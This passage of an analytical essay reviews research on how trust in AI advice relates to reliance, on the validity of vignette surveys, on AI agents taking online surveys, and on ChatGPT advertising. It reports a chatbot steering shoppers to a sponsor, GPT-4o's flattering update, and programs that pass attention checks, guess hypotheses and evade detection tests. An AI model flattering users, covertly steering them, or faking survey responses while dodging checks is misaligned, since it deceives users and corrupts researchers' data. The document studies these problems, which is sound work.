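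Kopka and colleagues think their new questionnaire did better because it asks how people feel about following a specific piece of advice, while older scales mostly ask what the system is like. This is plausible, but participants answered after making their final choice, so those who had just switched to the AI's recommendation had an obvious reason to agree with "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". The difference between the two correlations (0.35 and 0.24) could also be chance, since a standard test for correlations from the same people gives a p-value of roughly 0.09.

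The link between trust and following advice is similarly weak among experts. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then move the slider. They knew that the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, but not which of its ratings were right. Afterwards they rated their trust in it on a five-item scale. Trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variance in the weight they gave its advice.

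The strongest of these correlations comes from a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 Prolific participants eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents it had used as evidence. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw neither. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They rated their trust at the end, and these ratings correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the verdicts, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variance.

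The wording of the questions may also have helped trust scores predict whether people followed the advice. Four of the ten trust statements are about depending on the AI's information, for instance "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 work that reports the same results, calls the questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance", arguably a better name.

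The correlations that Warren and colleagues report can't all be right. The overall correlation between trust and agreement with the AI is positive, but the correlations within the three groups are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This is possible only if the groups are far apart, for example because one group both trusts the AI and uses it much more than the others do. These groups' average trust scores ranged only from 32.0 to 33.9 out of 50, and they used the AI's verdict for between 52 and 58 per cent of claims.

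A labelling mistake is the most likely explanation. The three negative values average −0.29, which is exactly the correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence documents. They probably calculated that correlation for each group and then mislabelled it as the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI. If so, the negative values make sense, because people who distrusted the AI checked its sources more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

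In a face-recognition experiment, trust predicted nothing at all. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked 56 Londoners whether 160 pairs of photographs each showed one person or two. Participants judged every pair alone and then again with the decision of a real face-recognition system. They knew that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests, and in this one it made no mistakes, so anyone who simply copied it would have scored 100 per cent. Nobody did. Mueller and colleagues measured adherence as the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved:

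adherence = (accuracy with the system − accuracy alone) ÷ (1 − accuracy alone)

Trust scores were almost uncorrelated with following advice (−0.04) and with how accurate people thought the system was (0.08). But the ten trust questions asked about the use of AI in general, and someone may dislike AI while accepting that this program is good at faces. The study also had only 56 people, so it could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.2.

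| Study | Trust measure | What it was compared with | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | This AI, including willingness to depend on it | Share of AI verdicts used | 0.43 | 18% |
| Kopka and colleagues | This piece of advice | Switching to the AI's choice | 0.35 | 12% |
| Kopka and colleagues | This system (automation scale) | Switching to the AI's choice | 0.24 | 6% |
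| Küper and colleagues | This system | Weight of advice | 0.24 | 6% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Technology in general | Switching to the AI's choice | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Mueller and colleagues | AI in general | Share of possible improvement achieved | −0.04 | 0.2% |

The more closely a questionnaire's wording matches the decision to follow advice, the better it predicts that decision. General attitudes to technology are nearly useless as predictors, though they may still have an indirect influence. Among the dermatologists, those who readily trusted technology relied on the AI more, and their higher trust in this particular system accounted for the difference.

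Common-method bias explains only part of the gap between these figures and the 70 to 88 per cent for intention. Behaviour is also hard to measure precisely. Kopka and colleagues recorded one decision per person, which is a poor measure of how someone usually behaves. A choice with only two outcomes also can't correlate perfectly with a finely graded score. Even when the outcomes are evenly split, the highest possible correlation with a bell-shaped trust score is about 0.8. More decisions per person would probably raise the correlations somewhat, although the dermatologists made 24 each and the link was still weak.

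People also rely on advisers for reasons other than trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, an interview study from 2026, students criticised AI's shallow reasoning and poor mathematics but used it anyway because it was available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A survey would accurately measure this student's low trust but poorly predict their use of AI.

A single trust score can also hide which kind of trust predicts reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people approved or rejected an expert's opinion before and after a conversation with an AI, and between 38 and 44 per cent switched from approval to rejection. With their initial view controlled for, trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, but the other dimensions of trust did not. The evidence is weak (p = 0.04), and it doesn't show that people would ignore dishonesty if they discovered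 it. But it suggests that the moral trust scores in the flattery experiments may be poor predictors of whose advice people will take.

### Separating good reliance from bad

Küper and colleagues also used two measures that, unlike these correlations, distinguish good reliance from bad. Both count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who starts with a wrong answer switches to the AI's correct one.
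- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which someone who starts with a correct answer keeps it against the AI's wrong one.

Suppose our customer chooses phone plans for ten relatives. She picks a plan for each, sees the assistant's recommendation, and makes a final choice.

| Relatives | Her first choice | Assistant's advice | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Right | Keeps her choice | 4 |
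| 1 | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Keeps her choice | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Switches for 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Keeps her choice for 1 | 1 |

Her relative AI reliance is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent. She ends up with seven good plans. Accepting every recommendation would also have given her seven, but with scores of 100 and 0 per cent. Ignoring the assistant would have given her six, with scores of 0 and 100 per cent.

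The two scores are most informative together. Someone who switches at random will switch about equally often whether the advice is good or bad, so her scores will add up to about 100 per cent. A total well above 100 means she can tell good advice from bad. Our customer's total is 117, but with only five disagreements, that could easily be luck.

The dermatologists' relative AI reliance was 10 per cent, because they corrected themselves in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they started out wrong and the AI was right. Their relative self-reliance was 85.6 per cent, because they kept 487 of the 569 correct answers that the AI contradicted. They rejected most advice that contradicted them, but they were more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice (14 per cent) than a wrong answer for correct advice (10 per cent), so the two scores add up to slightly less than 100.

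Part of that poor result may come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any final rating near the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who correctly rated a benign lesion at 35 and moved to 45 after wrong advice was therefore marked wrong. Another who rated a malignant lesion at 20 and moved to 50 after good advice was still marked wrong, despite moving in the right direction. The weight of advice counts every movement, and by that measure dermatologists did favour correct advice, but only slightly (d = 0.1).

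Trust affected the two scores in opposite directions. According to the published coefficients, each extra point on the five-point trust scale went with about 5 percentage points more relative AI reliance and about 7 points less relative self-reliance. More trusting dermatologists accepted more of the advice that would have helped them and more of the advice that misled them. (The paper says that trust explained 24.1 and 21 per cent of the variance in these scores, but its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent. The larger figures are probably correlations that someone printed as percentages.)

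Whether more trust improves decisions overall depends on the AI's accuracy. Across all the cases in the study, one more point of trust would mean about 69 more mistakes corrected (5 per cent of 1,384) and about 40 more correct answers changed to wrong ones (7 per cent of 569). The net gain is 29 of 5,352 judgements, or about half a percentage point. It is positive only because the AI was right 79 per cent of the time, while the dermatologists were right 64 per cent of the time on their own. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in trust would have done harm. This calculation also assumes that trust causes reliance, which a questionnaire at the end of the task can't establish.

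These measures discard every case in which the person and the AI agree, and the dermatologists agreed with the AI in most cases. On average, each dermatologist had about six cases that counted towards relative AI reliance and only two or three towards relative self-reliance. Scores based on so few cases are very noisy, which weakens any correlation with trust. Researchers need far more disagreements to get a reliable score for each person, or they can pool everyone's cases and give up individual scores. Perhaps for this reason, the field has no standard measure. Raees and Papangelis found competing definitions of appropriate reliance across their 22 studies, and the different metrics make results hard to compare.

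### Asking about trust during the task

A rating that comes before a decision is better evidence that trust affects behavior. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants solved 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, and then learned which answers were right. After each problem, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, so the researchers could compare each rating with the next decision.

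When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Since a doctor who disagrees with a correct diagnosis must have started out wrong, relative AI reliance was 32 per cent when trust was low and 60 per cent otherwise. So trust again increased switching to both wrong and correct advice, much more steeply than among the dermatologists.

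Differences between the two studies could explain this. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study received feedback after every case, so their trust could follow the AI's recent record. They had also rated their trust only one decision earlier. But the comparison between high and low trust may mix changes within one doctor with lasting differences between doctors, since a doctor who always gives high ratings may also always accept advice.

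Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI respond to these ratings by giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forcing people to pause before they answered also made them less likely to accept bad advice, but no more likely to accept good advice. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, so the largest improvements would probably be smaller in a bigger study.

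Such a system needs a measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason could not work this out accurately from people's behaviour in the task, so they had to keep asking. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out that answering a questionnaire can change what people do afterwards. A doctor who has to rate her trust 30 times may think harder about it than one who never has to. A chatbot with a hidden sponsor could also abuse the method by waiting until trust is high to recommend the sponsor's product.

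### When to use a questionnaire

Questionnaires are the right tool for studying attitudes. A company that wants to know whether customers resent undisclosed payments should ask them. It can't tell from their purchases, because resentful customers may stay for lack of an alternative and contented ones may leave for a cheaper site. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, likewise recommends the short S-TIAS for studying whether trust matches the evidence about a system, but warns that a high or low score can't establish good judgement.

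A questionnaire can also be the only ethical option. Kopka and colleagues used written cases because it would be wrong to make people with acute symptoms test an AI and fill in forms before they got help. When researchers do record what people do, trust ratings can help explain it. One person may accept a bad recommendation because she believes it, and another because she has no time to check it. A warning about the AI's errors might help the first person, but the second needs a quicker way to check.

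A trust score is the wrong measure for showing that a warning label protects people, that a new explanation makes advice safer, or that users can recognise a dishonest adviser, because those claims are about what people do when the advice is bad.

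## From online panels to real use

McGrath and colleagues' participants said whether they would follow a hypothetical assistant, and they did not have to act on their answers. Those answers predict lost customers only if people who have used the site react to its hidden sponsors as strongly as people who imagined using it, and then act on that reaction.

### From changed intentions to changed behaviour

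*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention, and then measured what they did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much.

If the same ratio applied to McGrath and colleagues' integrity stories, the effect on intention to follow the phone-plan assistant (d = 1.8) would become an effect on behaviour of about 1.0, and the effect for the car (d = 1.0) would become about 0.5. Both would still be substantial, but the estimates are probably too high. The ratio comes from much smaller changes in intention, and nobody knows whether it holds for larger ones. A treatment can also change behaviour in other ways, for instance by giving people practical help, in which case some of the 0.36 doesn't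 come from the change in intention. Most importantly, the ratio doesn't account for differences between people imagining they are customers and real customers.

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that written scenarios simplify real conditions, and that intentions should predict behaviour less well when people have little control over what they do or a lot to lose. For example, a customer may intend to leave the provider a dishonest site chose for her, but keep paying the bill because her contract has five months left.

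### Survey experiments checked against real decisions

Researchers can test both steps together by running a survey experiment on a decision that people have also made in real life. They had an unusually good opportunity in Switzerland, where some towns voted until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and then cast a secret ballot, so the real vote closely resembled a vignette study.

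For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) recruited 1,979 citizens from the same towns in 2014. Each judged ten screens of invented applicants, who varied on the same seven characteristics as the real ones, including age, education and country of origin. Some read a paragraph about one applicant at a time, as on the leaflets. Others saw a table of facts, or two applicants together, or had to choose between two. The researchers then compared each characteristic's effect in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

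| What participants saw | Average gap from real votes (percentage points) | Largest gap (percentage points) | Participants who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, forced to choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
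| The same forced choice, university students and staff | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The average gaps make the weaker designs look better than they were, because most characteristics barely affected the real votes. Country of origin was the exception, with voters 15 to 19 points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The side-by-side table reproduced that penalty almost exactly. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but none of its estimates for country of origin was distinguishable from zero.

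Hainmueller and colleagues attribute this to effort. Seeing two applicants together encouraged people to compare them, while people who saw one paragraph at a time were the most likely to accept every applicant without much thought. Someone who accepts everyone contributes nothing to any estimated effect.

McGrath and colleagues also used single paragraphs, but the Swiss result doesn't mean that they underestimated the effect of dishonesty. Each participant read one story containing one important fact about the system, so the hidden sponsors would be hard to miss. The study may instead have overestimated the effect, because the fact stood out far more than it would on a real website.

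Even the best Swiss design implied that voters would turn down about 21 per cent of the real applicants, when they had turned down 37 per cent. So a survey can correctly identify which features matter and still be a poor guide to how many people will say no. A company can't work out what share of its customers would leave from an average intention of 2.92 out of 7 for the dishonest phone-plan assistant.

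A later study found much less agreement between survey answers and real behavior. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships, and recorded which applicants got an invitation. Eight weeks later, they sent the same employers a survey asking them to judge nearly identical applicants, each with a cover letter, CV and school certificate. Of these employers, 480 completed the survey.

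| Applicant's characteristic | Effect on real invitations | Effect on invitations in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish instead of German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Some college without a degree, instead of school only | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

Employers may have hidden their prejudice in the survey. That would explain the first row, but it can't easily explain the second, because employers have no reason to be embarrassed about caring how much education someone has. The match was no better among employers who seemed less concerned with giving respectable answers, among those who took more time, or when the researchers limited the real applications to employers who had also answered the survey.

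The survey's overall invitation rate was close to the real one (59 per cent compared with 54 per cent), but its estimates of the effects were wrong. The Swiss surveys showed the reverse pattern. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that vignettes may work better for decisions that demand little of the person making them, unlike interview invitations, which take up an employer's time. If their guess is right, it is mildly encouraging for studies of AI advice, because following a chatbot's suggestion often demands little.

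### Why direction may carry over better than size

The size of an effect depends on almost every detail of a study. McGrath and colleagues told everyone about the hidden payments, described a definite loss and mentioned no competing considerations, such as a famous brand or a sick child in the next room. Changing any of these will make the effect larger or smaller. The direction of the effect depends on fewer details. Customers who find out about hidden payments should trust the site less, as long as the payments put off more people than they attract.

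A rough calculation shows how quickly the size can shrink:

average effect among all customers = share who find out × effect on those who find out × share who are free to act

The phone-plan integrity stories lowered intention by 2.30 points on a seven-point scale. In the book-shopping experiment described earlier, 22.3 per cent of people noticed that the chatbot was steering them. If the same share of customers noticed the hidden sponsors, and half of those could easily use another site, intention would fall by an average of 0.223 × 2.30 × 0.5, or about a quarter of a point. The figure of one half is invented, and the calculation assumes that people who don't notice the sponsors don't react at all. The effect would still be negative for any plausible values of the two shares.

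Two things can still reverse the direction of an effect. Something minor in the survey can outweigh a small effect, as with the German employers' views on education, but McGrath and colleagues' effects are large enough to make that unlikely. The more serious problem is that the vignettes show what happens when people learn that an adviser is dishonest, while a real dishonest adviser also influences people who never learn it, as the book-selling chatbot did. A company that counted only its sales would correctly conclude that the dishonest adviser had increased reliance.

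### Who answers, and how carefully

McGrath and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, all from the United States. These people are used to answering questions on a screen for small sums, so they are probably more at ease with software than the average phone customer. The Swiss study suggests that the choice of participants can affect results. When Hainmueller and colleagues repeated one of their designs with students and staff at a Zurich university, the results matched the votes far less closely than those of any other version, although the questions were the same.

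That failure doesn't mean every online panel is equally misleading. The students differed from the voters in age, education and probably politics, which all matter a lot on that issue. Resentment at hidden payments may be more widely shared. But nobody has checked the phone-plan result with people actually shopping for a phone plan, and an American sample can't show how people would react in countries where they expect more or less from companies.

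The results may also be dated. The first participants read the stories in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's public release, when most of them probably had little experience of asking a chatbot what to buy. Many people have since got used to AI advice, which could have made them more forgiving of its faults or quicker to suspect them. A gap in time doesn't always make a survey inaccurate. The Swiss survey came more than ten years after the votes and still matched them, but attitudes to immigration in those towns had stayed fairly stable, and attitudes to AI seem less likely to do so.

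Carelessness is an older problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes psychologist Justin Sulik, who reckons that 5 to 10 per cent of online responses are junk, depending on the platform. He partly blames researchers who pay too little for long, boring tasks.

Careless answers usually make effects look smaller. Trust differed by 2.26 points between the two phone-plan integrity stories. If a tenth of readers skipped the story and answered at random, their answers would not depend on which version they saw, and the gap without them would be about 2.5 points. So careless answers can't explain why the effect is large.

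It can distort the level of trust, though, to a degree that depends on the questionnaire. People who fake their survey answers say yes more often than no, according to a series of studies by Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch. Someone who gives the highest rating to all 12 statements of the Trust in Automation Scale scores 4.5 out of 7, because researchers reverse the scores for the five negative statements. The same person scores 7 on the shorter S-TIAS, which has no negative statements. A researcher who uses the S-TIAS on a poor-quality panel may therefore report more trust than participants feel.

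Some participants are also not who they say they are. Litman's team showed pictures of everyday objects to people with a record of bad data on Mechanical Turk, and 96 per cent gave the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. Video interviews confirmed that respondents who looked like bots were real people, often with limited English, who wanted the money. Mechanical Turk had weaker checks than Prolific, but the findings mean that a sample of "US participants" sometimes includes people elsewhere who use US accounts.

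Low stakes are harder to fix than carelessness, because even a careful participant loses nothing by trusting or rejecting an imaginary assistant, while a bad phone contract in real life can cost hundreds of dollars.

### Answers written by AI

Researchers now also have to ask whether their respondents are people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program Westwood built to take surveys by itself. It receives an invented identity, remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a person and makes typing mistakes. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attempts. It could also read a vignette and answer the manipulation check correctly, guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. An experiment full of such respondents would show a clear effect whatever people really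 thought.

Westwood showed that this is possible, but not that it is common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that people in this debate tend to conflate: a person who gets help from a chatbot with some answers, a program that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and a program that operates on a panel by itself, with an account history that passes the platform's checks. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

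Three studies have since tried to measure how often AI is involved.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail them. One test hides an instruction in transparent text that only software will read, and another flags typing that is too fast or too even. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded 250 participants' keystrokes, pasting and switching of browser tabs in the summer of 2025 to check for AI help with written answers. The largest study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms.

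| Study | What it looked for | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests (2.4% of people tested in person did) | 6% | 41% |
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of AI help with written answers | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Software taking the survey by itself | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The large study has a conflict of interest because Prolific paid for it, employs two of its authors and built its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and objects that nobody outside the company can test the tool. But Zhang and colleagues' independent result supports the same conclusion. Their rate for Prolific was 6 per cent (12 of 200 people), which is not reliably different from the rate among people they had watched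 in person.

To see whether a more sophisticated program could go undetected, Zhang and colleagues asked experts to build agents that would evade their tests. Only one succeeded, and its designer had seen the tests in advance. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Using it would lose money for now, but this deterrent will weaken if the cost of running such programs falls.

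For some studies, participants who get help from a chatbot are a bigger problem than autonomous programs. Xu and Malkin estimate that under 10 per cent of Prolific participants do this, while Westwood reports that 34.3 per cent of a 2024 Prolific sample admitted using AI for written answers. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. These figures measure different things, and someone may paste text for an innocent reason. Asking participants not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin made this request of 50 Prolific participants and found no sign of AI use among them.

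This casts little doubt on the 2023 vignette results. Programs that could take a survey by themselves weren't generally available even in the summer of 2025, and a person who only has to click a number from 1 to 7 gains little by consulting a chatbot. The recent experiments with live conversations are more vulnerable, because participants had to type and some may have used another chatbot to write their messages.

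How much damage AI answers can do depends on the size of the effect under study. If a is the share of responses that come from AI,

measured effect = (1 − a) × effect on people + a × effect on AI

Suppose a story lowers people's trust by 2 points, while AI respondents, which guess the hypothesis, lower their ratings by 4. If 6 per cent of respondents are AI, the measured effect is 2.12, close to the true 2. Now suppose a warning label lowers people's trust by only 0.1 points and the AI's ratings by 2. With 6 per cent AI respondents, the measured effect is 0.21, about twice the true effect. With 41 per cent, it would be 0.88. Measuring the small effects of labels and disclosures therefore requires a sample with fewer AI respondents than measuring the large effects of hidden sponsors.

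Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people they tested in person. Once they removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average dropped to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been chance.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Paid recommendations now appear in a real chatbot. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with adult users of its free and cheapest tiers in the United States. In a 26 March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. By August it had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan.

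Steady trust in ChatGPT doesn't contradict the phone-plan study, in which sponsorship more than halved the distance between average trust and the bottom of the scale. McGrath and colleagues varied whether sponsorship affected the list of plans. OpenAI labels its ads as sponsored, displays them apart from the answer and says that advertisers have no influence on what ChatGPT recommends. If the company keeps to this policy, its ads are closer to the honest version of the phone-plan story, in which sponsorship didn't affect the list. If anything, we would expect steady trust based on the vignettes.

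The report also gives too little detail to count as a test. OpenAI chose the metrics and didn't publish the questions behind them or the number of people who answered. It also didn't say whether it had compared users who saw ads with a random group who didn't. People who disliked the ads could pay for a higher tier, accept fewer free messages in exchange for no ads, or leave. If the metrics covered only those who still saw ads, the average would have excluded the most annoyed users. OpenAI made the statement about six weeks after the test began and had a financial interest in reporting good news. The statement may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

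Even a perfectly measured trust score can't reveal a bias that nobody has noticed. To show that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertisers, an auditor would have to compare its recommendations with and without advertisers in the market.

When pollsters asked people beforehand how they would react, the answers were much gloomier.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, February 2026 | 1,085 US adults | 63% said ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed |
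| Forrester, February 2026 | 409 users of AI answer services in the US, UK and Canada | 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads |
| Xu, Chen and colleagues, April 2025 | 48 people | 4.2% found ads in AI answers acceptable, and 64.6% found them unacceptable |

The Ipsos figures come from Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026). The research company Forrester published its figures in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) and did not weight its sample to represent any country. The smallest survey is a preliminary step in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a way to auction advertising space. More than a third of the comments from that survey's participants were about trust and objectivity, and one person worried about hidden ads leading to "unconscious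 biased choices".

Ipsos and Forrester surveyed different people and asked different questions, but their results are compatible. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 46 per cent of people (63 + 83 − 100) would trust the service less but keep using it.

The Ipsos result and OpenAI's statement can also both be true. People who hadn't yet seen the ads may have pictured something worse than a labelled box under the answer. Asking whether ads would reduce trust also encourages people to say yes, since agreeing has no consequences for them. Or trust may have fallen in ways that the company's metrics didn't capture. Finding out which of these happened would require answers from the same users before and after the ads arrived.

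### A flattering update that tested well

OpenAI explained what went wrong with an earlier change to ChatGPT in a more revealing account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot markedly more flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the model's training. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

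Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who trialled the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the new version because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

This case is the closest thing to a field result on an adviser whose integrity got worse. It shows that a company can collect favourable ratings from real users of its own product while its adviser is becoming less honest. The unease of a few experts was a better sign of the problem than the ratings, which is a good reason not to read too much into ChatGPT's trust metrics. The case doesn't prove that users enjoyed being flattered, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.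 The experiments described earlier are also divided on whether extra flattery makes a chatbot more popular.

### Using AI without trusting it

Organisations' records of every decision can show how professionals use AI advice when the consequences are real. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate and see a program's risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, which created an accidental experiment on the effects of the program's performance.

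The workers changed their decisions after the program was introduced, so they were using it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. Like the clinicians and image judges in the simulated tasks, they had their own information. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, whereas a phone customer has no comparable information for checking a ranked list.

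Decision records don't include the workers' reasons, though. The approval rule made it easier to follow the program than to override it, so some workers may have accepted recommendations they doubted. Rules can also prevent staff from relying on a tool they trust, as when an employer bans it.

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The contrast is starker among programmers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent).

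It can be reasonable to use an assistant without trusting it. Suppose a customer could save $80 a year by spending four hours comparing phone plans herself. The assistant takes ten minutes, but she suspects that its sponsors' influence will cost her $30 of the saving. She would be giving up $30 to save almost four hours, so even though she distrusts the assistant, she should use it if she values her time at more than about $8 an hour.

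A programmer has an even better reason, because code is often easy to test. When an answer is easy to check, people can use a source they expect to be wrong quite often. Checking is harder for the customer, so the sponsor's influence costs her money.

Habit also keeps some people using an AI, without any calculation. Forrester expects heavy users of ChatGPT to put up with ads because they have built their searching and working routines around it. Someone who opens the same app every morning doesn't decide each day whether it deserves her trust. Others have no alternative when they need help, like the student quoted earlier who was stuck on an assignment at two in the morning.

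So if a newspaper exposed the comparison site's hidden sponsors, most customers might stay but stop following its advice. To find out, the company would have to compare how often customers chose the top plan, and how many scrolled to the second page, before and after the story.
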